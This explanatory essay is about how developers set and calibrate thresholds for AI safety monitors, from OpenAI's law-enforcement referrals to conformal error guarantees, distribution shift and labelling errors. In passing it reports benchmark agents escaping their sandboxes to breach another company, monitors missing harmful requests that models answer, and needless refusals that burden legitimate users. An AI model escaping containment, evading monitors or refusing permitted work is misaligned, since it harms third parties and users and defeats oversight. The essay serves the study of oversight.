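On October 30, 2026, OpenAI disclosed in a post called *Community safety report and new protections for teens* that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September (summarised in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits*, 2026). OpenAI said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plans, but it published no accuracy figures.

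Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that OpenAI didn't say how many referrals led to arrests or charges, which countries received them, or how the total compared with earlier quarters. OpenAI's regular report on government requests for user data counts the requests that authorities sent to the company, 309 in the second half of 2025, but not the referrals that the company sent to them. So outsiders can't tell how much the number of referrals rose after OpenAI changed its criteria.

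Even if the number of referrals did rise, we couldn't tell from that alone whether the new criteria are better, because looser criteria will produce more referrals whether or not the additional people referred are dangerous. More than 200 referrals in a quarter is about one for every four million weekly users on Platformer's figure, so OpenAI still refers very few people. But many of those referrals could be false alarms, and many dangerous people could still go unreferred.

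OpenAI supported its claim with links to two news reports, one about a cyberstalking case in Florida and the other about a Brazilian man suspected of planning violence. Police arrested him after OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. Rijo writes that the authorities held him for 54 days and released him on August 13 with an electronic bracelet, which puts the arrest around June 20. If those dates are right, OpenAI made the referral before the third quarter began, so it can't be one of the 200.

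The Brazilian case also shows how hard it can be to classify an alarm as true or false. The man's lawyer denies that he is guilty and argues that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. If he is innocent, a false alarm put him in custody for nearly two months, a far greater harm than a biologist suffers when a weaker model answers a question. If he intended violence, the referral may have saved lives. Because the police intervened, nobody can observe what he would otherwise have done.

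OpenAI could still publish useful evidence. It could ask police forces which referrals led them to weapons, written plans or other signs of preparation, and report the share that did. That share would be an imperfect estimate of precision, since some dangerous people leave no such evidence. To learn about misses, the company could have independent experts judge a random sample of the banned accounts it did not refer, without knowing the original decision. This would reveal inconsistent judgments, though few users in any sample of manageable size would go on to commit serious violence.

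The October post also announced new automatic triggers. ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation that shows signs that someone is fixating on violence, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after this happens several times. These actions are much less severe than a police referral, so a false alarm does less damage. However, OpenAI published no estimate of how often the triggers will interrupt novelists, historians or frightened people who want to talk about an attack in the news.

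OpenAI plans to issue a Community Safety Report twice a year. The first, due in early 2027, will cover July to December 2026. The company has promised examples, policy changes and "relevant data" on its safeguards. It has not committed to publishing error rates, as Rijo points out for the system that estimates users' ages. A second referral count would allow a comparison with the third quarter, but the rates of false alarms and misses would remain unknown.

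## Which error should a trigger favour?

Suppose OpenAI published both error rates for its police referrals, and they showed that it referred 50 innocent people for every attack it prevented. People could still disagree about whether the company had set its threshold well, because that depends on how bad each error is. Decision theory has a short formula for turning that judgment into a threshold.

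### From costs to a threshold

Let p be the probability that an exchange is dangerous, given everything the monitor has observed. If the developer acts, it makes a mistake with probability 1 − p, at a cost of C_false. If it doesn't act, it makes a mistake with probability p, at a cost of C_miss. Acting has the lower expected cost when

p × C_miss > (1 − p) × C_false

which rearranges to

p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

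*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits this rule to the computer scientist Charles Elkan. Only the ratio of the two costs matters, so neither error needs a dollar value. If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, gives the example of a false alarm four times as bad as a miss, which puts the threshold at 80%. For safety triggers, a miss is usually the worse error. If it is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/1,001, or about 0.1%, and the developer should act even on an exchange that is 99.8% likely to be harmless.

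This may sound like a licence to flag almost everything, but when danger is rare, even a probability of 0.1% takes strong evidence. Bayes' rule can be written with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the exchange is dangerous than if it is harmless. With a base rate of 1 in 100,000, the odds of danger start at 1 to 99,999. Raising them to 1 to 1,000 takes a likelihood ratio of about 100.

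The next table applies the rule at this base rate to the hypothetical classifier described earlier, whose scores average 40 for harmless exchanges and 60 for harmful ones.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Act above a probability of | Likelihood ratio needed | Score threshold | False-alarm rate | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 73 | 0.05% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 10 | 61.5 | 1.6% | 56% |
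| 100,000 | 0.001% | 1 | 50 | 16% | 16% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0001% | 0.1 | 38.5 | 56% | 2% |

In the first row, the best trigger misses 90% of harmful exchanges, even though a miss counts as 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Lowering the threshold to 60 would catch about 40 more of the 100 harmful exchanges in 10 million, but would add more than 220,000 false alarms. The developer would do better to switch the trigger off than to use that threshold. With the better classifier from the same example, which gives harmful exchanges an average score of 70, the best trigger would miss about half of them and have a false-alarm rate of 0.12%.

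The rule also assumes that p is right. A score is calibrated if, among all exchanges with a score of 0.1%, 1 in 1,000 is dangerous. *On the Interpretability of Conditional Probability Estimates in the Agnostic Setting* (2015) proves that a decision-maker who has only a calibrated score can do no better than treat it as the true probability. But if a developer calibrates a classifier on a test set in which half the exchanges are harmful, a likelihood ratio of 100 corresponds to a score of 99%. A threshold of 0.1% on that scale would be far too low for real traffic, where harmful exchanges are much rarer.

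That error is easy to correct if the developer knows the real base rate. Overconfident scores are harder to deal with. According to *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention for Imbalanced High-Stakes Decision Support* (2026), a fixed cost threshold doesn't guarantee any particular error rate when scores are overconfident. Checking the scores near 0.1% takes a lot of labelling, because 10,000 exchanges with that score should contain only about ten dangerous ones.

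### One signal, several responses

The loss from a false alarm depends on the action the alarm triggers. The benefit of a true alarm does too, because C_miss is the harm that action would have prevented. The invented figures below illustrate how much the threshold can vary between actions.

| Action | Cost of a false alarm | Harm prevented if the danger is real | Act above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log entry | 1 cent | $1,000 | 0.001% |
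| Human review | $10 | $50,000 | 0.02% |
| Fallback to a weaker model | $5 | $10,000 | 0.05% |
| Halted release | $100 million | $10 billion | 1% |
| Police referral | $20,000 | $80,000 | 20% |

The first three actions and the referral concern one user. A halt concerns a flaw in the model that many people could exploit, so both of its figures are much larger. One alarm can be evidence of both dangers, for example if a user extracts weapons instructions by a method that would work for anyone.

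On these figures, the developer should log and review an exchange with a 0.1% chance of being dangerous, and let a weaker model answer it, but should not refer it to the police. With a single threshold for all these actions, the developer would either refer thousands of innocent people or fail to log cases that an investigator might need later. The halt has a lower threshold than the referral, although a false halt costs 5,000 times as much as a false referral, because a halt could prevent much more harm.

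*Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) works out the thresholds for a system that can clear a case, send it to a person or act automatically. If p is the probability that a case is a real problem, review is better than clearing the case when the expected cost of a miss, p × C_miss, is greater than the cost of a review. Acting automatically is better than review when the expected cost of a false alarm, (1 − p) × C_false, is less than the cost of a review. In a heart failure example, the system clears patients whose risk is below 5%, acts automatically at 80% or above, and sends the rest to a person. These thresholds imply that a miss costs as much as 20 reviews and a false alarm as much as 5.

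The formula assumes that reviewers never make mistakes. If they recognised only half of the dangerous cases, a review would prevent half as much harm, and the lower threshold would rise from 5% to 10%.

A review also produces evidence for the next decision. The trigger described earlier, with 1.8% precision, is far too weak to justify a police referral on its own. But if reviewers confirm 90% of the dangerous cases they read and 1% of the harmless ones, a confirmed case has a 62% chance of being dangerous. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes similar layers for monitoring the company's own agents: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigating agent, a further automated investigation and a human response.

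Even for a single action, the right threshold can differ between cases. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) points out that an agent's mistakes can do more harm when it has more access. A monitor should therefore need less evidence to interrupt an agent that controls part of a power grid than to interrupt one that edits a copy of a spreadsheet, provided the interruption is safe.

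### What an unreliable monitor can justify

Some of the tools developed by Anthropic's interpretability team translate a model's internal activity into text. Anthropic runs monitors based on such tools in production, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

A developer can still use the cost rule to decide how to act on such a monitor's alarms. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of dangerous cases, the base rate is 1 in 100,000, and the false-alarm rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 1%. The chance that an alarm is true is then 1.8% at the lowest false-alarm rate and 0.09% at the highest. On the invented figures above, even the lower chance is enough to justify a human review or a fallback. It isn't enough for an action that requires a 1% chance. An alarm can therefore trigger a check by a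 person or a second monitor, but it shouldn't by itself trigger a shutdown that requires a 1% chance.

A primary line of defence must also be trustworthy when it raises no alarm. Neel Nanda, who works on interpretability at Google DeepMind, is optimistic about using it to demonstrate that a model is misaligned, "but failure to do so tells us little" (quoted by Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*). A developer that removed other safeguards because an interpretability-based monitor had found nothing would be relying on the monitor's least certain kind of result.

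Lindsey reports a growing concern that monitors that read a model's answers and written reasoning will catch less, because newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. A monitor's miss rate could therefore rise even if its threshold stays the same.

### The case for sensitive triggers

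A developer can restore an account that it wrongly suspended, but it can't undo the release of a pathogen that its monitoring missed. Users also complain about false alarms, which helps engineers adjust the classifier, whereas a large enough catastrophe might leave nobody alive to make adjustments.

The two errors also harm different people. Many false alarms hurt the developer, which loses customers, while most of the people harmed by a miss may never have used its product. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that people mostly don't choose to be exposed to cyber risks from AI, and that public pressure may change safety standards only slowly. A developer that considered only its own losses would set its thresholds too high, so outsiders have good reason to push for lower ones.

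A missed signal can do much more harm than a false alarm, as an incident in July 2026 shows. AI agents working on a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain them, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI later reported that its current monitor of written reasoning, which wasn't running at the time, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. Even dozens of needless pages would have been worth tolerating to prevent a break-in at another company, but to judge the monitor fairly we would also need to know how often it raises false alarms.

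Paul Christiano, who runs the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, said in a 2026 lecture that catastrophe is plausible enough to prepare for whether its probability is 5%, 50% or 90% (quoted by Henry). The cost rule supports this, since all three estimates lead to the same decision if the threshold for preparing is 0.1%. But the argument doesn't apply to individual exchanges, where people may disagree about whether the chance of danger is 0.001% or 0.1%, and the threshold may lie in between.

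### The case for sparing triggers

False alarms can cause permanent losses too. If a hospital's security staff get a weaker model's answer, they may not find a flaw before an attacker does. If a researcher loses access and a treatment is delayed, restoring the access later won't help patients who have already died.

Every human review also exposes a private conversation to a stranger. This harm is hard to express in dollars, and it extends to people whose conversations are never flagged. Someone who expects a stranger to read their messages may decide not to ask about suicidal thoughts or a violent partner.

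False alarms do more harm than their total number would indicate because they cluster on people whose ordinary work resembles misuse. The tenth false alarm that a chemist receives in a week may do more harm than the first, since a needless refusal that is a nuisance once a year makes a product useless when it happens every hour.

A more sensitive trigger can increase the number of dangerous cases missed overall. Suppose a trigger catches 90 of 100 dangerous cases and reviewers recognise 90% of those, so they stop 81. The developer then lowers the threshold and the trigger catches 97, but reviewers have ten times as many alarms to read and recognise only 70% of the dangerous cases caught, so they stop about 68. The study of hospital nurses described earlier suggests that such a decline in recognition is possible.

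These arguments count mainly against severe actions taken on weak evidence. They are strongest for police referrals, because a wrongly arrested person can't get back the weeks spent in custody. They are weaker for delaying a model that might enable a mass-casualty attack, since most of the benefits would be delayed rather than lost. The privacy objection applies even to the least severe responses. A developer can reduce the loss of privacy by having another model read an exchange before any person does, but can't eliminate it.

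The case for a sensitive trigger works only if its supporters treat the harm of a catastrophe as finite, even if enormous. If they treated it as infinite, the threshold would be zero, and the developer would have to act on every exchange, however innocent.

### Putting a number on expected harm

One objection is that any finite cost for a catastrophe is a guess, and the formula makes it look like a measurement. One reply is to break the guess into parts that others can check. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) does this for each type of cyberattack by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the damage per success.

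One estimate for ransomware and similar attacks on large companies starts with 50,000 attempts a year and assumes that a model adds another 10%. If 60% of those 5,000 extra attempts succeed and each success does $4 million of damage, the added harm is $12 billion a year. Over ten types of attack, the total is about $68 billion for a model that is available through a public programming interface and is as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026.

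| Input | Value | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cybercrime damage without AI | $500 billion (90% interval: $100 billion to $1 trillion) | Published estimate based on victim surveys and security spending |
| Success in a simulated 32-step network attack | 6 of 10 attempts | Test by the AI Security Institute |
| Division of the damage among ten types of attack | For example, $80 billion for password phishing | Authors' assumption, fitted to the $500 billion total |
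| Extra attempts due to AI | 2% to 20%, depending on the type | Authors' assumption |
| Success rate of AI-assisted phishing | 12%, against 10% without AI | Authors' assumption |
| Exposure if only vetted users have access | 0.1% to 9% of public exposure | Authors' assumption |
| Benefit to defenders | Zero | Authors' simplification |

Using the test result as a real-world success rate is an assumption. When Anterola and colleagues multiplied separate estimates for each phase of such an attack, they got 8.4% rather than 60%, and they did not resolve the discrepancy. Varying cybercrime damage alone across its range puts the $68 billion total anywhere between about $14 billion and $136 billion.

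They compare these totals with $1 billion a year, a figure taken from a California law that applies it to a single incident. The total for public access exceeds $1 billion across the whole range. The total for vetted users is $0.32 billion, but it would exceed $1 billion if vetting let through just over three times as much risk as they assumed, and nobody has measured how much risk vetting lets through.

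The model's dollar estimates also don't distinguish a dangerous system from its less capable predecessors. Even for a system that never completed the simulated attack, the estimate is about $50 billion, because most of the harm comes from phishing, simple malware and other common crimes. A $1 billion trigger would have fired for that system as well as the dangerous one. Anterola and colleagues therefore don't base their proposed trigger on the dollar estimate. It fires when the lower confidence bound on a system's rate of completing the simulated attack is above zero. They intend this to prevent one lucky run from firing the trigger, but with their method a single success is enough to put the bound above zero.

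A larger gap in the estimate is that it assumes no benefit to defenders. If defensive AI prevented 75% of the added harm from the most common attacks, the total would fall to about $31 billion. Even a perfect estimate of harm would supply only C_miss. The cost rule also requires C_false, which includes everything users lose when a developer withholds a model.

Anterola and colleagues propose no working threshold for biological weapons. Sophisticated attacks are so rare that there are no data on how many people attempt them, how often attempts succeed or how many people they kill. Experts can estimate these numbers, but nobody can check the estimates against past attacks.

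### Combining data with expert judgment

Jackson and colleagues suggest using a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and each arrow shows that one quantity affects another. In their phishing example, a model's skill at writing convincing messages affects the success rate of attacks, which affects the chance of crossing a risk threshold. When new evidence changes one probability, the network updates the others.

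Some inputs can come from data. Jackson and colleagues cite an industry group's count of phishing attacks, which rose from 274,681 in the second quarter of 2020 to 1,130,393 in the same quarter of 2025. They also cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in AI-automated phishing messages, compared with 12% for traditional ones. Choosing and connecting the nodes is partly a matter of judgment. Experts also fill in missing probabilities, and each estimate counts in the network as if it came from a certain number of observations.

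The weight given to an expert's estimate can greatly change the combined rate. Suppose an expert puts the success rate of an attack at 30%, and researchers then observe 20 successes in 40 attempts. The combined rate is 46% if the expert's estimate counts as 10 observations and 36% if it counts as 100.

Jackson and colleagues do not propose a definitive threshold. They acknowledge that no dataset of intolerable outcomes exists for validating a network, and that deciding which risks are intolerable is a social question rather than a statistical one. A network could improve the estimate of p and show which assumptions affect it most, but people would still have to decide how many false alarms to accept.

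### Ranges and tolerable miss rates

A developer often doesn't need to know exactly how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose experts agree only that it is between 100 and 100,000 times as bad. The threshold for acting then lies between about 1% and 0.001%. A 5% chance of danger is above the threshold wherever it falls in that range, and a one-in-a-million chance is below it. The disputed number matters only for the cases in between, and the developer can send those to a less drastic response such as review.

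A trigger can also use a range of estimates. For biological risk, Anterola and colleagues sketch a future rule that would simulate many possible values for how much a model raises an attacker's chance of success. It would fire if the 90th percentile exceeded a set level, for example a doubling. A 10% chance of a doubling would then be enough, so the rule favours false alarms over misses. The rule would count a model's help only with the hardest stages of an attack, such as obtaining or delivering the agent, and the expert estimates it needs don't exist yet.

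The developer could also choose a tolerable miss rate directly, without first deciding how bad each type of error is. To miss no more than 5% of harmful exchanges, the hypothetical classifier needs a threshold of about 43.6 points, which flags 36% of harmless exchanges. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, that threshold is best only if a miss is about 360,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Even if the developer never stated that ratio, anyone who knows the base rate and both score distributions can calculate it and ask whether the developer would defend it.

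## How can a monitor's threshold be set to a known error rate?

The hypothetical classifier's scores follow known bell curves, so anyone can calculate its error rate at each threshold. A real developer has to estimate the error rate from examples. The estimate may be wrong because there are too few examples, or because they differ from the inputs the monitor later receives. Only the first problem has an exact solution.

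### Limiting one error and minimising the other

In the Neyman–Pearson approach, the developer sets a limit on one kind of error, then chooses the rule within that limit that makes the fewest errors of the other kind. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) classification algorithms and NP receiver operating characteristics (NP-ROC)*, turned this idea into a procedure for any classifier that produces a score. The procedure requires neither a base rate nor an estimate of how bad each error is, although whoever picks the limit makes that judgment implicitly.

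With a single score, the best rule is the lowest threshold that keeps false alarms within the limit. If the limit is 0.1%, the hypothetical classifier needs a threshold of about 71 and misses 86% of harmful exchanges. The better version, which gives harmful exchanges an average score of 70, needs the same threshold and misses 54%.

A developer can also set a limit on misses and minimise false alarms within that limit. Tong and colleagues' main example is cancer diagnosis, where telling a sick patient that they are healthy is the worse error.

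### From labelled cases to a threshold

Suppose a developer wants false alarms on at most 0.1% of harmless exchanges and can collect 10,000 harmless exchanges for calibration.

1. Finish training the classifier and freeze it.
2. Collect exchanges from the traffic it will monitor, excluding any used in training, and ask reviewers to label them.
3. Score the harmless ones and sort the scores from highest to lowest.
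4. Pick a score near the top of the list as the threshold, so that only a few harmless exchanges score higher.
5. Run the trigger on harmless exchanges that played no part in the earlier steps, and count the alarms.

The developer has to recalibrate the threshold with fresh cases after any update to the classifier, as *ConformalGuard* recommends, because the old threshold was set using the old classifier's scores.

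In step 3, a long conversation or agent run counts as one case. If a monitor scores every action and fires when any score is too high, the developer should record the highest score in each run, because false alarms accumulate over a run. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a false-alarm rate of 5% per action becomes a 40% chance of at least one false alarm over ten actions if the errors are independent.

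If step 4 leaves ten exchanges above the threshold, which is 0.1% of 10,000, the true false-alarm rate will still exceed 0.1% for about 58% of samples, because each sample of 10,000 gives a somewhat different threshold. Similarly, when Tong and colleagues simulated 1,000 datasets with a 5% limit, only about half of the thresholds had a true rate within the limit. Cross-validation, which averages the error over five parts of the data, did no better.

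So the developer needs a margin for error. How large it must be depends on what the developer wants to promise.

### Two guarantees

Schirmer and colleagues calibrate their monitors in two ways. Let ε be the highest false-alarm rate the developer will accept, n the number of harmless calibration cases, and k the number of those that score above the threshold.

The first method, conformal risk control, chooses the lowest threshold for which

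(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ ε

The formula adds one imaginary false alarm to the sample. If the next harmless exchange comes from the same source as the 10,000, it is equally likely to take any place in the combined ranking of 10,001. Its chance of landing in the top ten is 10/10,001, just under 0.1%, so the developer can set the threshold with nine calibration cases above it.

This guarantees that

average true false-alarm rate ≤ ε

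where the average is over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. But the developer draws only one. With nine cases above the threshold, the true rate exceeds 0.1% for about 46% of calibration sets, and lower rates in the others balance this out.

The second method gives a guarantee that holds for most individual calibration sets:

P(true false-alarm rate ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ is the accepted risk of drawing a misleading calibration set, often 5%. The method calculates an upper confidence bound on the false-alarm rate and chooses the lowest threshold at which this bound is no higher than ε. Schirmer and colleagues use an approximate bound, while Tong and colleagues and Gao use the exact binomial distribution. In the exact version, k can be as large as possible provided that

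P(k or fewer false alarms in n cases, if the true rate is ε) ≤ δ

If the true rate were 0.1%, a sample of 10,000 would contain four or fewer false alarms 3% of the time, and five or fewer 7% of the time. So the developer can leave at most four cases above the threshold.

| Harmless calibration cases | Cases allowed above the threshold, average guarantee | Cases allowed, 95% guarantee | Average true rate under the 95% guarantee |
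|---|---|---|---|
| 999 | 0 | No valid threshold | None |
| 2,995 | 1 | 0 | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 9 | 4 | 0.05% |
| 100,000 | 99 | 83 | 0.08% |

The last column shows the drawback of the stronger guarantee. With 2,995 cases, the trigger typically raises only a third of the false alarms that the developer would accept, so it misses more harmful exchanges than it has to. More data narrows the gap between the actual and accepted false alarm rates.

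Neither guarantee establishes how likely a particular alarm is to be true, which also depends on power and the base rate. The guarantees also don't limit the false-alarm rate for any particular user, and some groups, such as chemists, may have a far higher rate than average.

Setting a threshold on correct probabilities doesn't guarantee the intended false-alarm rate. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) gives an example, worked out here for 100,000 agent runs. A monitor correctly gives 99,000 of the runs a 0.5% chance of success and the other 1,000 a 50% chance. The developer wants to stop at most 1% of the runs that would succeed, so they stop every run with less than a 1% chance. This rule stops about 495 of the roughly 995 runs that would have succeeded, a false-alarm rate of about 50%.

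### How many cases are enough?

Both methods need the fewest harmless cases when none of them scores above the threshold. The average guarantee then requires 1/(n + 1) to be at most ε, where n is the number of harmless cases and ε is the target error rate, so a 0.1% target takes at least 999 harmless cases.

For the 95% guarantee, suppose the true false-alarm rate is ε. The chance of no false alarm in n independent cases is (1 − ε)ⁿ, and this must be at most 0.05:

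n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − ε)

For ε = 0.1%, n is 2,995. Because ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − ε) is about −ε when ε is small, n must be about 3/ε. This is the "rule of three". If something never happens in n independent cases, its true rate is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, drug regulators require the rule for side effects that didn't appear in a trial. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* recommends the exact formula because it also works at other confidence levels. At 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

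The same formula applies to misses. To show that a trigger's miss rate is below 5%, a developer must test it on 59 dangerous cases and it must catch them all, because a trigger that missed 5% would catch all 59 only 4.8% of the time. If the trigger misses one, the developer needs 93 cases in total, with no other misses.

In one test of an agent that operates business software through a web browser, Gao had only 23 independent harmless tasks for calibration. A 5% false-alarm limit requires 59 and a 10% limit requires 29, so no threshold was valid and the monitor never fired. Gao rightly doesn't count this as a false-alarm rate of zero, because such a monitor also catches nothing.

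### A valid threshold can still miss most of the danger

Schirmer and colleagues tested both methods on mathematics and on harmful conversations. In the mathematics test described earlier, a separate model graded each step of solutions by Mistral-7B, which solved 26% of the problems, and by Claude Haiku 4.5, which solved 90%. Another model, OpenAI's o3-mini, labeled the solutions by comparing their final answers with the correct ones.

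Two datasets covered harmful content. FineHarm contains single exchanges, and the monitor's signal came from a small model trained on similar examples from the same dataset. The other contains long conversations in which people tried to get harmful answers from an Anthropic model. For these, the monitor's signal came from Llama Guard, a general safety classifier.

Both methods kept false alarms within the promised limits. Power was close to 100% on FineHarm but stayed below 80% on the long conversations. A weak signal can cut power sharply, as the earlier comparison of two mathematics signals showed, but it doesn't break the guarantee, because the guarantee covers only harmless cases. Even a random score would satisfy a 0.1% limit, but it would catch only 0.1% of the harmful exchanges.

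The monitors flagged wrong mathematical solutions after about half of the steps. E-valuator, a sequential test that combines evidence from successive steps, caught more of the wrong solutions but took much longer, which matters if each further step can do harm.

The researchers also set limits on the miss rate instead of the false-alarm rate. The miss rate stayed within its limit, but strict limits produced many false alarms, especially for Claude. When the researchers compared signals, they used false-alarm limits from 5% to 50%, far looser than the 0.1% a chatbot might need. The mathematics is the same at 0.1%, but the results don't show how much power to detect real problems would remain.

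A monitor's scores can also be too coarse to set a threshold precisely. *ConformalGuard* used 2,000 legitimate emails to calibrate phishing and spam classifiers to a 1% false-alarm limit. Claude Sonnet 4 gave every email one of only 11 scores, so moving the threshold past one score could release or flag a large batch of emails. A threshold chosen the ordinary way, on a validation set, had a false-alarm rate of 4.0%. Conformal calibration reduced that rate to 0.8%, but the share of bad emails caught fell from 93.8% to 87.5%. With GPT-4o, which used ten scores, the share caught fell from 88.7% to 56.4%. Averaging three runs of GPT-4o with some randomness produced finer scores and raised the share caught to 73.2%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%.

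### When later cases differ from the calibration set

Both guarantees assume that later harmless cases come from the same source as the calibration cases. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested this assumption with detectors that identify jailbreaks from a model's internal activity. The detectors were calibrated on 200 prompts from a curated set of instructions, and the threshold was then applied to harmless prompts from real users. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) compared two collections of real conversations. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tested a text-similarity guardrail and changed the request templates and source formats between calibration and testing. Gao used different tasks to calibrate and test a monitor of an agent that had received malicious instructions through a tool.

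| Test | False alarms in calibration | False alarms on later harmless cases |
|---|---|---|
| Tehabsim and colleagues, one detector on four models | 5% target | 12% to 27% |
| *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, five monitors | 1% | 2.0% to 3.6% |
| *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, two models | 0 of 192 | 7.8% and 36% |
| Gao, two monitors | 10% target | 19% and 20% |

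Chance doesn't explain these gaps. By the rule of three, 0 in 192 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, far below 7.8%. Gao calculated that the lower of the two test results would occur less than 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases had come from the same source. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation*, the stricter threshold failed to keep false alarms low and also cut detections for one model from 11 of 19 to 1 of 19.

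According to *ConformalGuard*, the false-alarm rate can rise by at most the size of the shift between the calibration data and live traffic, measured as the largest difference in probability that the two give to any set of cases. This limit helps little when the target rate is very low. If 1% of harmless traffic is of a kind absent from the calibration set, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% could rise to about 1.1%. A new school year or a launch in another country could easily change traffic that much.

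### Dangerous examples are harder to sample

A developer can draw harmless cases from its own traffic, but usually has to rely on old or staged attacks for the dangerous ones. A guarantee about the rate of missed attacks covers only attacks from the same source as those used to set the threshold.

The cases also have to be independent. Tehabsim and colleagues found that all the prompts in one collection of jailbreaks shared one underlying request and differed mainly in the strings of characters added to get past the safeguards. In the formula, 59 such prompts may count for little more than one independent case. Tehabsim's team built a replacement with 850 different requests, but all of them still use the same kind of attack.

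Reusing training examples causes a similar problem, because a classifier may recognise a case it has already seen. Gao found that 207 of the 969 test requests in a public dataset for predicting refusals also appeared in the training set. Gao's results held up without the duplicates, but a developer can't know that before checking.

Test cases may also be easier to catch than the ones that matter. A monitor is most useful for requests that the model answers, but in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, five monitors caught refused requests 1.1 to 3.2 times as often as answered ones. At the highest ratio, a monitor that caught 96% of refused requests would catch only 30% of answered ones, and a test set made mostly of refused requests would overstate how often it catches the answered ones.

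### What labelling errors do to the threshold

Suppose the calibration set of 10,000 includes five harmful exchanges that reviewers labeled as harmless. A good classifier gives them high scores, so they make up five of the nine exchanges above the threshold. Only four harmless exchanges remain above it, and the false-alarm rate falls to about 0.05%, half the target. The better hypothetical classifier would then miss about 61% of harmful exchanges instead of 54%.

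Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that harmful cases hidden in the reference data make the threshold too strict as long as they tend to score high. Yao, Rava and colleagues (2021), in *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision*, found the same effect with Neyman–Pearson thresholds. In one of their examples, 15% of the cases under each label are mislabeled, and the threshold is meant to limit one type of error to 5%. With plenty of data, the true rate of that error is only about 0.6%, but the rate of the other error rises from 36% to 70%. Their correction works only if experts supply reliable lower limits on how many labels are wrong. An unbiased estimate of that number isn't enough to keep the guarantee.

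Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and label harmless exchanges as harmful. The developer then removes these exchanges from the calibration set, which makes the threshold too low because reviewers are most likely to mislabel exchanges that look suspicious. Bashari and colleagues found that removing the highest-scoring cases without checking them can push the false-alarm rate above its limit.

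Reviewers who mislabel 0.5% of harmless exchanges therefore cannot verify a false-alarm rate of 0.05%. In a million harmless exchanges, a trigger with that rate raises 500 false alarms, but the reviewers make 5,000 mistakes. If the mistakes are random, the threshold hardly moves. If they all fall on the highest-scoring exchanges, the developer excludes those 5,000 from the harmless set and sets the threshold so that about 500 of the rest score above it. The trigger then raises 5,500 false alarms, a rate of 0.55%. The rate calculated from the reviewers' labels is 0.05% in both cases.

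The labels are even less useful for counting misses. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, a million exchanges contain about ten harmful ones. If the reviewers' mistakes are random, they will wrongly report about 5,000 misses.

### Better labels, or none

The threshold depends only on the highest-scoring cases, so Bashari and colleagues suggest that experts relabel those, perhaps 50, and remove only the ones they confirm as harmful. In their experiments, this recovered much of the lost power without exceeding the false-alarm limit.

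A second reviewer can help too. If two reviewers each mislabel 0.5% of harmless cases independently, both will be wrong about only 0.0025%. But if they share a tenth of their mistakes, the joint error is about 0.05%, as large as the false-alarm rate they are trying to measure. Shared mistakes are likely when both reviewers lack the same information, and adding a third reviewer who also lacks it wouldn't solve this. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 50 posts that most reviewers had judged safe although the social network had labelled them. Some were replies that the reviewers had read without the rest of the conversation.

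A developer may not need labelled data to set a threshold for a target false-alarm rate. If 1 in 100,000 exchanges is harmful, an unlabelled sample of 100,000 contains about one harmful exchange, so treating the whole sample as harmless barely changes the threshold for a 0.1% target. Cunningham and colleagues used a similar shortcut when they chose thresholds by the share of WildChat conversations flagged. The shortcut fails when harmful traffic is common compared with the target rate, and an attacker could push the threshold up by flooding the service with harmful exchanges during calibration.

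### Recalibration and audits of silent cases

Recalibrating on recent traffic accounts for changes in harmless use, but it may reveal that the monitor was weaker than it seemed. Tehabsim and colleagues controlled false alarms better by recalibrating on real users' prompts, but then found that some detectors missed most attacks of certain kinds. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, setting the 1% false-alarm limit on the harder collection of conversations raised the number of requests one monitor let through from 162 to 270 out of 344. Some of its earlier detections had depended on accepting more false alarms than the limit allowed.

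A developer can use a detector that watches for changes in the scores to decide when to recalibrate, but this adds another trigger that can make errors. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, found that mixed production traffic multiplied one such detector's false alarms by 5.4 unless the detector was recalibrated on representative traffic.

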